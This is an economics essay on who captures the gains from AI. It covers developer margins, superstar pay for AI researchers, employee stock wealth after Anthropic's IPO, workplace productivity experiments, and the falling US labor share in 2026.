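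Prices would be more informative if developers also published their running costs. Suppose the price of a job falls from $10 to $5 while the cost of running it falls from $5 to $1. The customer pays half as much, but the developer's margin rises from 50% to 80% of the price. A falling price for the same capability therefore doesn't show that customers receive most of the gain. A better test is whether the developer can still charge several times its running cost after a rival or an open-weight model becomes equally good. If it can, customers are probably reluctant to switch, and the excess profits may last. If it has to cut its price close to its running cost, customers get the benefit.

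Research spending is another test of whether an AI company can keep its profits. When competition is close, a developer has to keep paying for better models just to keep its customers. If Anthropic or OpenAI could let training costs shrink as a share of revenue for several years without losing business, its position would be much safer than it appears today. A rising profit margin alone wouldn't show this, because a company can raise its profit for a while by spending less on its next product.

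If prices rose after a developer failed or merged with another, that would suggest AI was following the path of earlier digital platforms. The surviving developers would have trouble charging more if new companies quickly took the failed developer's place. xAI's rapid rise is an encouraging precedent, but it happened when training a leading model was much cheaper.

Profits could also move between suppliers without helping customers. If chips became plentiful and Nvidia's margin fell, developers' costs would drop. If competition among developers were strong, they would pass the savings on to customers. Otherwise their own profits would rise by about as much as Nvidia's fell, and the money would go to different shareholders. Determining whether the industry as a whole is collecting a rent would require comparing the combined profits of chipmakers, cloud companies and developers with their total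 investment.

Comparing the prices of AI services would miss a developer that stopped selling its best model and used it to enter other industries. Such a company could design drugs or write software more cheaply than its competitors, and the rent from its model would then show up in the profits and market shares of those industries.

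## Experiments and pay records: whether AI widens pay gaps among workers

AI can make some people rich through pay as well as profits. AI developers give a sizable part of their revenue and shares to employees they can't easily replace, which widens pay gaps at the very top. In most workplace experiments, though, AI has helped the weakest workers most.

### Small differences in ability, large differences in pay

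Economists often explain extreme pay with Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). According to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, Rosen started from the puzzle that the best performers in fields from comedy to classical music earn far more than the second best, although most customers would notice little difference between them.

Rosen's answer was the size of the market that one person can serve. Suppose students would pay $10 more for a course with the country's best statistics teacher than for one with the second best. In a classroom of 30, that advantage is worth $300. If both teachers record their courses and a million students want one, it is worth $10 million, and recording takes no more work than teaching the classroom. The better teacher could also match the other's price and win nearly all the students.

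This works only if extra customers cost little to serve and quantity can't make up for quality. A plumber can visit only so many homes in a day, so the best plumber in a city can't earn a thousand times as much as an average one.

The size of a company can have the same effect as the size of an audience. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008) fitted a model of this kind to large US companies and estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016%. The top executive earns about six times as much as the 250th because 0.016% of a very large company is a lot of money.

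How much more one AI researcher is worth than another depends largely on the computing budget. If one researcher's ideas made all of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments 0.1% more productive than another's would, the difference would be worth about $900 million. The same improvement would be worth $1,000 to a university lab that spends $1 million on computing.

But researchers receive that money only if employers compete for them. Suppose a researcher is worth $300 million to one developer, $100 million to another and $5 million to anyone else. The first developer has to pay a little over $100 million. If the second goes out of business, the first has to pay only about $5 million. Competition between developers therefore moves money from shareholders to researchers, while a monopoly could keep most of it.

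Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, describes a disagreement with Rosen about whether stars are more talented than their rivals. Rosen believed that they are, even if their success is out of proportion to their ability. Adler had argued in 1985 that stars can emerge among equally talented artists, because people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the work with others who know it. Something similar could happen in AI research. Large teams build the leading models, so an employer may find it hard to tell who contributed what, and may pay extra for anyone whose name is on a famous paper.

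### What AI companies pay

The best-known offers date from the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new AI laboratory. The New York Times reported that Meta offered the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke about $125 million over four years, and doubled the offer after he turned it down. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Very few people received offers this large, and the offers consisted mostly of shares, so their final value depended on Meta's share price.

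Pay for ordinary employees has also been very high. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay that year averaged about $1.5 million across its roughly 4,000 employees.

*AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) quotes an estimate Andrew Benson made before Anthropic's stock-market listing on November 19, 2026. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, its roughly 5,300 employees would hold options and share awards worth $331 billion, or $62 million each on average. This excludes the stakes of the seven controlling co-founders.

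The company's filing broadly supports the estimate. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth the share price minus that fixed price. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so at a valuation of $2 trillion each share would be worth about $111. At that price, the awards in the filing are worth $316 billion, about 5% less than Benson's figure. The table applies the same calculation to other prices.

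| | Share price | Value of employee awards | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $235 billion | $44 million |
| Close on the first day | $97.17 | $277 billion | $52 million |
| At a $2 trillion valuation | about $111 | $316 billion | $60 million |
| December 3 | $119.68 | $342 billion | $64 million |

These amounts change quickly. The shares fell below the offer price on November 24, according to Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). The December 3 price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, reports a five-day gain of 46%. Each $1 change in the share price adds or removes $2.9 billion, or about $550,000 per employee.

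The averages are also rough. Share awards usually vest over several years, so recent hires could lose part of theirs by leaving. Some awards may belong to former employees, and the filing's figures leave out shares that employees already owned outright. According to the headline of *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026), staff gained $430 billion overnight, but that figure is the total value of staff holdings, including the founders', not a one-day gain.

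An employee's stake depends heavily on when they joined. On Benson's figures, people hired in 2024 would have $200–300 million each at a $2 trillion valuation, and those hired in 2026 would have $10–20 million. Early employees took more risk, and some may have been exceptionally good, but the 2024 hires are unlikely to have been some 17 times as able. Most of the difference comes from the rise in the share price after they joined. An option at the average exercise price of $2.91 lets an employee buy a share for less than 1/28 of the offer price.

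Rosen's theory therefore fits the offers to individual researchers better than it fits Anthropic's workforce as a whole. A typical Anthropic employee became rich by owning part of a company that investors came to value highly. US statistics may record much of this money as wages, because most share awards count as wages for tax purposes when employees receive the shares or exercise their options. An AI boom can then show up in the data as growing pay inequality even when the cause is the rising value of capital.

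Anthropic's employees are about 3 in every 100,000 US workers. Their gains can raise the top 0.1%'s share of pay but don't change the gap between, say, a well-paid accountant and a shop assistant, which depends on what AI does in ordinary jobs.

### Experiments in which weaker workers gained most

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) asked 453 college-educated professionals to do writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases and short reports. Everyone did the first task without AI, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. That half finished about 40% faster, and graders who didn't know who had used AI rated their work 18% higher. Barr, citing these results, notes that the people who did worst on the first task improved most.

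The gap narrowed partly because ChatGPT did much of the writing. About two thirds of its users said they had submitted its first answer without editing. People who submit a chatbot's text will receive similar grades, however well they write themselves.

A larger study, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed more than 5,000 customer support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The final version of the study reports an average productivity gain of 15%, while Manning (2024), in *AI’s impact on income inequality in the US*, gives 14%. New and less skilled agents gained much more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

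The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked well, so it passed the best agents' methods on to the other agents. The best agents received no extra pay for this.

Later experiments found the same pattern in better-paid work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Ali Merali gave 300 professional translators models of different strengths. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model made translators about 12% faster. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, which suggests better models may narrow the gap further.

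### Experiments in which stronger workers gained more

The results differ when people have to judge whether the AI is right. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested an AI adviser over WhatsApp with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Access had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse.

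An early analysis suggested that the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. Owners may also need business sense to recognize good advice. Cutting prices can bring customers to one shop and ruin another, and an adviser that knows the business only through short messages can't easily tell which will happen. Mistakes are also more serious for an owner, who may lose a month's profit by taking poor advice, than for a support agent, who loses a few minutes by picking a poor reply.

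Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, found that the AI model GPT-4 improved the work of 758 management consultants on some tasks but made it worse on another. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, quality rose by 43% among below-average consultants and by 17% among the rest. On a task that required combining spreadsheet data with interview notes, GPT-4 tended to give a convincing wrong answer, and consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who worked without it.

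One widely reported study should not count as evidence. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool for discovering materials had nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a large company, while the bottom third gained little. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

Overall, AI narrows the gap in output between workers when it can produce a good answer by itself, and can widen the gap when people have to choose among its answers or notice its mistakes. Better models can handle more tasks by themselves, but they also let people hand over much longer pieces of work, which may be harder to check.

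### Newer tools and agents

In most of these experiments, AI suggested text and a person decided what to do with it. Agents carry out many steps by themselves, so a developer who uses one, for example, spends less time writing code and more time describing what the code should do and checking the result.

In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), Suproteem Sarkar studied companies that used the programming tool Cursor. After Cursor's agent became the default, their output of finished code rose by 39% relative to similar companies. More experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often, apparently because they gave it clearer plans. Cui and colleagues found the reverse with the earlier assistants. Because the companies and workers in Sarkar's study chose how to use the tool, it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

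The research organization METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR reported that newer tools probably sped programmers up, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably because many programmers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of speed, but it shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a problem for any study that relies on their own estimates.

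AI may also slow down learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use AI were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without AI. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. The quiz took place the same day, so it didn't measure effects over a career. But if experience makes people better at directing agents, novices who let AI do the work may produce more now but fall behind later.

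### From output to pay

None of these experiments shows that pay gaps narrowed, because earnings also depend on the price of the work. Suppose two freelance writers sell reports for $150 each. AI raises the stronger writer's output from 12 reports a week to 16, and the weaker writer's from eight to 15. The table shows their weekly earnings in three cases. In the last case, AI lets newcomers write 14 reports a week, and they are willing to work for $900 a week.

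| | Before AI | Price stays the same | Customers spend the same total | Newcomers can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per report | $150 | $150 | $97 | $64 |
| Stronger writer's earnings | $1,800 | $2,400 | $1,550 | $1,030 |
| Weaker writer's earnings | $1,200 | $2,250 | $1,450 | $960 |

AI shrinks the pay gap between the two writers from 50% to 7% in every case. When the price stays the same, both earn more. When customers spend the same total, the weaker writer earns more and the stronger one earns less. When newcomers can do the work, both earn less, so the gap between writers and managers widens even as the gap between the two writers narrows. A manager who makes $3,000 a week used to earn 2.5 times as much as the weaker writer, and now earns about 3.1 times as much.

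Manning makes the general point that when AI can supply a skill, the skill becomes less scarce and employers pay less extra for it. The more AI raises weak workers' output, the more likely it is that untrained people can also do the job. An experiment with a few hundred people can't detect this effect on pay, because too few workers have the tool for the market price of the skill to change.

Earlier technology provides some evidence of this. In *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) studied four decades of US data on how automation changed the tasks in each occupation. When machines took over the simpler tasks, as happened to accounting clerks, the remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose and fewer people could do the job. Inventory clerks also lost routine tasks to computers, but theirs was one of the occupations where machines took over the tasks that required expertise.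 In those occupations, more people entered and wages fell.

A salaried worker's pay may not change, at least at first. If an employee writes a report in 40% less time, the employer can assign more reports. The employee gains only by negotiating a raise, finding a better offer or quietly taking some of the saved time off. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed Danish workers in occupations where chatbots are useful and linked their answers to payroll records. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and only 3–7% of the resulting gain reached them as higher pay. These are early results, and pay may adjust as contracts come up for renewal. By contrast, the freelancers in the example receive the whole gain right away if prices hold.

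The workers who gain most from AI may be those employers need least. Manning imagines customer support teams in which AI answers most questions and a few people handle the difficult cases. A company would probably give those jobs to its experienced agents, so the novices who gained most from the assistant would be the first to lose their jobs. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI was doing the work of 700 agents, but it began hiring customer service staff again the following year because quality had suffered. Early signs that companies are hiring fewer young workers in some occupations would fit Manning's account.

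### Who uses AI

Nearly all the experiments compare people who do the same job. But much of the inequality in pay is between jobs, and workers in better-paid jobs have had more chance to benefit from AI. Manning and his co-authors estimated how many tasks in each US occupation a system like GPT-4 could speed up. The estimate was highest for occupations that paid about $90,000 a year and stayed high for those that paid more. Of the jobs in the experiments he reviewed, only customer support was poorly paid, at around the 20th percentile.

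Suppose a junior analyst earns $80,000, a senior analyst $120,000 and a cleaner $30,000. AI raises the junior analyst's pay by 30% and the senior analyst's by 10%, and leaves the cleaner's unchanged. The senior analyst now earns 1.3 times as much as the junior analyst, down from 1.5, but the junior analyst earns 3.5 times as much as the cleaner, up from 2.7. Researchers whose experiment included only the analysts would conclude that AI had reduced inequality.

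Actual use of AI is just as uneven. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, which Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of workers with a high school education or less. If using AI raised a worker's output by 15%, and pay rose equally, average pay would rise by 6.5% in the first group and 1.5% in the second. The ratio of the first group's average pay to the second's would rise by about 5%, a small change compared with the existing pay gap.

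The survey counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who runs agents all day, so it could understate the difference. Barr suggested that people who use AI more intensively, or who have the most advanced and expensive models, might gain more than those who use basic models. Training would help some of the others catch up, but many people with less education do physical or face-to-face work where a chatbot is of little use.

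Low use is a disadvantage only if AI helps the people who use it. As Barr pointed out, if AI mostly replaces workers, those whose jobs it doesn't affect are better off. This is why the wage gap narrows in the main scenario of Rockall and colleagues' model of Britain. So the same facts about who is exposed to AI can support opposite predictions about pay. In the Federal Reserve survey, workers who used AI were more likely to expect it to improve their careers than to replace their jobs.

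### Whether AI will make researchers less scarce

The highest-paid people in AI are working to automate much of their own job. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz says the filing also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

The effect on pay depends on how much of the work AI takes over. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week writing code and running experiments, and one day deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI takes over the coding and experiments, the researcher can spend all five days on those decisions and direct five times as many projects. If the company has enough chips to run them all, and the extra projects are as valuable as the old ones, the researcher could be worth up to five times as much.

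If chips are scarce, the company can't run more projects, so it needs only a fifth as many researchers. It will keep those with the best judgment. Each will direct five times as much work, so by Rosen's reasoning a small advantage in judgment will be worth five times as much. Partial automation could therefore raise the pay of a few leading researchers while most of their colleagues lose their jobs or take a pay cut.

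This would end if AI could also choose the projects and judge the results. As in Korinek and Suh's model, employers would then pay a researcher no more than the cost of using AI for the same work. Jackson and Kanik predict that AI builders' pay will keep rising faster than GDP, but they assume that only people can build AI, so their prediction would no longer hold. The money that developers now spend on scarce researchers would go to chipmakers or shareholders, or to customers if competition lowered prices.

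Anthropic seems well placed whether AI replaces the most talented people or keeps making them more productive. Smith, who owns some of its shares, describes its staff as a hedge against the second outcome. Employees are hedged too, because they hold shares in the company that might replace them. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) describes rules under which non-founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Those who keep the rest would lose their salaries if AI took over their work, but would share in the profits as owners. A researcher who joined after AI took over that work would have no scarce skill to sell and no shares bought at $2.91.

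## Labor statistics: jobs, wages and the workers' share of income

Workers' share of income in the US fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level in the official series that economists most often quote, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series began in 1947. It peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57%.

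Workers receive about $53 of every $100 that businesses produce, down from $66 at the peak. If they received 60% of today's output, their average pay would be about 14% higher. This assumes output would be the same with a higher labor share, which Autor and Kausik would dispute because they think a lower share has helped output grow.

### What the series counts

The bureau divides workers' pay and benefits by the value of what businesses produce. The figure covers the "nonfarm business sector", roughly three quarters of the economy. It leaves out farms, government, nonprofit organizations and the rental value of homes that people own and live in.

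Self-employed people complicate this calculation because their income is partly pay for their work and partly a return on their tools, premises and reputation. The bureau assumes they earn the same hourly pay as employees and treats the rest as capital income. Suppose a consultant works 2,000 hours and makes $200,000, while employees earn $45 an hour. The bureau counts $90,000 as labor income and $110,000 as capital income. If the consultant's income rises to $300,000 for the same hours, all of the extra $100,000 counts as capital income, and the labor share falls even though a worker earned the money.

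According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr said in November that changes in how statisticians assign income to labor and capital explain part of the long decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Data on corporations provide another check, because corporations have employees but no self-employed owners. In the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026), employees' share of output fell by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 (for example, from 57% to 56.6%), after rising slightly a year earlier. So the way self-employment is measured doesn't fully explain the recent fall, though the fall in these companies was small until late 2025.

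Stock-based pay can raise the labor share, because the statistics generally count it as wages. If Anthropic's employees turned $100 billion of their stock awards into taxable pay in one year, the US labor share would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. That would look like workers recovering some of their lost share, even though nobody outside the company would earn more.

| Series | Counted as workers' income | Divided by | Latest figure |
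|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | Pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Whole economy | Employees' pay and benefits | Gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Nonfinancial corporations | Employees' pay and benefits | Output of these corporations | Down 0.7% over the year (third quarter of 2025) |

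The whole-economy figure comes from the Commerce Department. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. The 49.6% is lower than the 52.8% partly because the Commerce Department counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay, so the gap doesn't mean that workers lost three points in a quarter.

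The labor share in the nonfarm business sector probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that unit labor costs, the pay per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. The labor share is unit labor costs divided by the price of output, so it fell unless businesses' prices fell at least as fast. If prices rose at an annual rate of 3%, the share would have been about 52.3%.

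The bureau revises these figures as more data come in. Its first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, but it later lowered the figure to 53.7%. That revision is nearly half as large as the drop between the first and second quarters.

### Prices and pay in the second quarter

By definition, the labor share falls when prices and output per hour together grow faster than hourly pay. If AI were replacing workers, output per hour should rise, because fewer people would produce the same amount. A jump in prices can lower the share even if businesses don't change how they produce things.

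In its first report on the second quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that hourly pay and benefits rose at an annual rate of 2.7%, but fell at a rate of 3.1% after adjusting for consumer prices, which means that prices were rising at about 6%. Output per hour rose at a rate of 1.4%. These figures imply a drop in the labor share of about 0.6 percentage points in the quarter, 0.4 because prices rose faster than pay and only 0.2 because output per hour rose. The actual drop was 0.9 points. The other 0.3 may come from revisions, or from the prices businesses charge rising faster than consumer prices.

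In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. If oil prices fall back or wages catch up, workers could regain some of what they lost in that quarter, but higher productivity would not reverse in the same way.

AI might also be holding pay down without replacing anyone. Employees who fear being replaced may not ask for a raise, even when inflation is high. Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already holding pay down. But wages often lag behind a sudden rise in prices, so slow pay growth in one quarter is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

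### Whether AI is the cause

Most of the decline in workers' share of income happened before modern AI existed. Barr dates its start to 2001, after a long period in which the share stayed between 60% and 65%. By the 2010s, the share had already fallen at least nine of the 13 points between its 1960 peak and today's figure. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

The fall sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year, so AI could still have contributed to the latest part. Barr lists three causes researchers have proposed for the longer decline, and AI could intensify all of them: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power.

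Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that recent productivity gains largely predate AI. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and hiring restraint by companies that had hired too many people after the pandemic. In the second quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 1.7% while hours worked grew only 0.3%. Profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP. Daco thinks that "productivity growth protects margins, not income," and that AI has so far only increased concentration.

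The productivity record gives Daco some support. According to The Productivity Institute, output per hour grew by 2.0% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, and for most of that time few businesses used AI much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised its estimate for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Productivity grew by 2.1% in the latest twelve months, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If AI had begun to replace many workers in 2026, productivity growth should have sped up, but over the twelve months as a whole it didn't.

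This isn't conclusive, since growth might have slowed without AI. Hiring Lab (2026) considers early effects of AI one possible reason output keeps growing faster than hours, along with general efficiency gains and a better match between workers and jobs. Comparing industries would be a better test. If AI is responsible, productivity should have risen most, and the labor share fallen most, in the industries that adopted it earliest, and these changes should have started after adoption. If those industries were already diverging from the others in this way in 2018, Daco's explanation fits better.

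Evidence about the return on capital is similar. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who finds that nonfinancial corporations have earned unusually high returns since the pandemic. Feroli describes a "level shift" from the years before the pandemic to those after it. AI spread gradually from late 2022, so it would probably have raised returns gradually rather than all at once.

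AI can also lower the labor share by raising the profits of the companies that supply it, even if other companies' staff are unaffected. If all of Nvidia's operating profit, about $310 billion a year, counted as US business output, removing it would raise the labor share from 52.8% to about 53.5%. Perhaps half of that difference is new, since Nvidia's revenue doubled over the past year. This estimate is close to an upper limit for Nvidia, because some of its profit may count as other countries' output. Even so, a few companies' profits can account for a noticeable part of one year's fall in the labor share, though not for the decline since 2001.

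Daco doubts that the labor share has a natural floor at 50%. But he points out that in the 1990s a few companies gained first from new technology, then cheaper software spread and wages rose. If AI follows the same course, productivity should start to grow faster at companies that use AI rather than build it, and competition for workers should then raise pay.

### Data centers and other investment

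In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) says he thinks the AI boom is hurting workers by raising interest rates, regardless of what AI can do. When the economy is near full employment, borrowers are already using all the credit available at the current interest rate. A company that wants to build data centers has to attract money away from other uses, which pushes rates up. Homebuilders and manufacturers that can't afford the higher rate cancel their projects. Economists usually associate this effect with government borrowing.

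The canceled projects would have employed more people. In a second essay, *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) cites the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Building it takes many workers for a while, but running it takes only 50 to 150. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs.

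The comparison probably overstates the difference where data centers displace housing. Total fixed assets include houses, and a finished house also employs almost nobody. The gap is more relevant where data centers displace factories or warehouses.

Krugman also doesn't predict that each data center will leave 10,000 people out of work. Near full employment, most of them find other jobs, but they have less equipment to work with, so employers aren't willing to pay them as much. The effect on wages is likely to be gradual. Roytburg reports that US net imports of AI servers reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. If $450 billion of spending entirely replaced other investment, then at $700,000 per worker it would take the place of equipment for about 640,000 people, or 0.4% of the workforce. In the standard production function, with a capital share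 of one third, wages would fall by about 0.1% if σ is 1 and by 0.3% if σ is 0.5. The effect would matter if this continued for several years, but it can't explain much of what happened to pay in 2026.

If σ is below 1, as most estimates suggest, crowding out also lowers the labor share. In an industry that loses equipment, wages fall while each remaining machine earns more, because machines have become scarcer. With σ at 0.5, losing $450 billion of other investment would lower the labor share by about 0.1 percentage points. The growth of data centers and chip companies, which pay out little of their income as wages, would lower it further.

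A rise in unemployment could test the argument that AI investment crowds out other investment. Krugman notes that crowding out applies only near full employment, because in a slump money and workers are idle, so one company's spending need not displace another's. The economy seems to have been near full employment at the start of 2026. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, described unemployment in February as close to its long-run level. If AI investment keeps rising in a recession, it should stop reducing other investment.

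A sudden fall in data-center construction would be another test. Interest rates should drop, housing and factory construction should recover, and wage growth should follow later. Comparing cities with and without data centers would be less informative, since companies borrow in national markets and a canceled apartment building may be a thousand miles from the data center that took its funding.

So far the evidence is mixed. Housing is weak and interest rates are high, as the theory predicts, but the Federal Reserve would probably have kept rates high after the rise in oil prices even without an AI boom. Roytburg also mentions a Chicago manager who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centers. If so, some of the builders and suppliers working on data centers would otherwise have had little work. And to the extent that foreign investors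 fund the data centers, the money isn't taken from American homebuilders.

### Studies of jobs and wages

Researchers test whether AI is causing job losses by comparing workers in occupations exposed to it with workers in occupations that aren't. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of these studies, and their results are mixed.

The most widely discussed study is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), who used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of US workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and followed employment in each age group before and after generative AI became common. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. They compared workers within the same company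 to rule out the possibility that exposed jobs were concentrated at struggling companies. Older workers in the same occupations saw little change in employment, and pay in the exposed jobs rose.

Young people's employment in exposed jobs can fall by 13% relative to other jobs even if just as many young people have work as before. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. Companies then stop hiring for 70 of the exposed jobs, and the 70 people who would have filled them find other work. The exposed group shrinks to 930 and the other group grows to 1,070, a relative fall of 13%, though only 7% of the exposed jobs are gone. Some of the 70 may earn less than they would have in the exposed jobs, which a count of jobs can't show.

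Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, which gave them better information about who uses AI and let them compare workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that hadn't. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in employment among young Danish workers, but it wasn't linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. The effects on earnings were close to zero.

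That is roughly what one would expect. The time savings they measured, and the small part that reached workers as pay, imply a raise of at most about 0.2%, or $100 on a $50,000 salary, which is very hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in pay.

Davis (2026) compares sectors of the US economy. Employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest since late 2022, but wages there haven't fallen. AI may be making the remaining workers more valuable, or average wages may have held up because lower-paid workers left. Suppose a team has five senior programmers on $150,000 and five juniors on $80,000, for an average of $115,000. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises by nearly 8%, to about $124,000, even though nobody has received a raise. Only data that follow the same people over time can separate the two explanations.

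Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025) examine whether the mix of occupations across the US workforce has changed faster since ChatGPT appeared than it did when computers and then the internet spread through workplaces. They find the mix broadly stable, with no large movement out of occupations exposed to AI.

This is compatible with the 13% figure. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations hold 1.5% of all US jobs, a 13% fall in their employment removes 0.2% of jobs, too few to show up in the overall mix. Even if those jobs had all paid an average wage and output stayed the same, losing them would lower the labor share by only 0.1 points, a small fraction of its fall in the second quarter alone.

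More recent assessments haven't settled the matter. In July 2026, Barr saw little economy-wide displacement, citing a survey of corporate executives and a study of job postings at companies that adopt AI, both from March. He also saw evidence that young people were finding it harder to get started in some occupations, citing a March study by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. By November, according to Reuters, he also saw some evidence that AI was raising demand and adding jobs.

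### Why the studies disagree

The US and Danish researchers agree that young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI. They differ on whether AI caused the fall, largely because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure what AI could do in an occupation, while Humlum and Vestergaard measure whether an employer uses AI.

Estimates of the effect of AI exposure can pick up other changes that hit the same occupations at the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut back. Comparing workers within a company removes only part of this problem, because a software company may decide for reasons unrelated to AI that it has too many programmers and enough accountants.

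Young workers would also suffer most from almost any slowdown in hiring. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each year ten leave and it hires ten replacements. If it decides to shrink by five people, it can hire five instead, which halves the openings for newcomers without laying anyone off. Barr said in February that US job creation had been near zero over the previous year, as had growth in the labor force. In such a market, fewer young people would probably have jobs even without AI, although that alone doesn't explain why the exposed occupations did worse.

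Measuring adoption has the opposite weakness, because AI can eliminate jobs at companies that don't use it. Suppose one translation agency adopts AI, cuts its prices and takes half of a rival's customers. The rival lays people off, while the adopter keeps all its staff. Comparing the two agencies would make AI appear to protect jobs. Companies may also stop hiring juniors because they expect to use AI next year, and a survey of current use would count them as non-adopters. So the lack of a link in Denmark weakens the case that AI caused the decline but doesn't refute it.

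Danish unions also negotiate much of the country's pay, which could delay any effect on wages, and companies may behave differently in the United States than in Denmark. A US study that combined payroll records with each employer's use of AI, and followed workers after they left their jobs, would help more than another ranking of occupations.

### Effects that would not show up yet

All of these studies compare groups of workers, so they can miss effects that every group shares. If displaced programmers compete for jobs in sales and teaching, pay in those occupations may fall too. The gap between exposed and unexposed workers would then look small even though both were worse off. If AI makes the whole economy more productive and raises demand for all workers, the same comparison would make AI look more harmful than it is.

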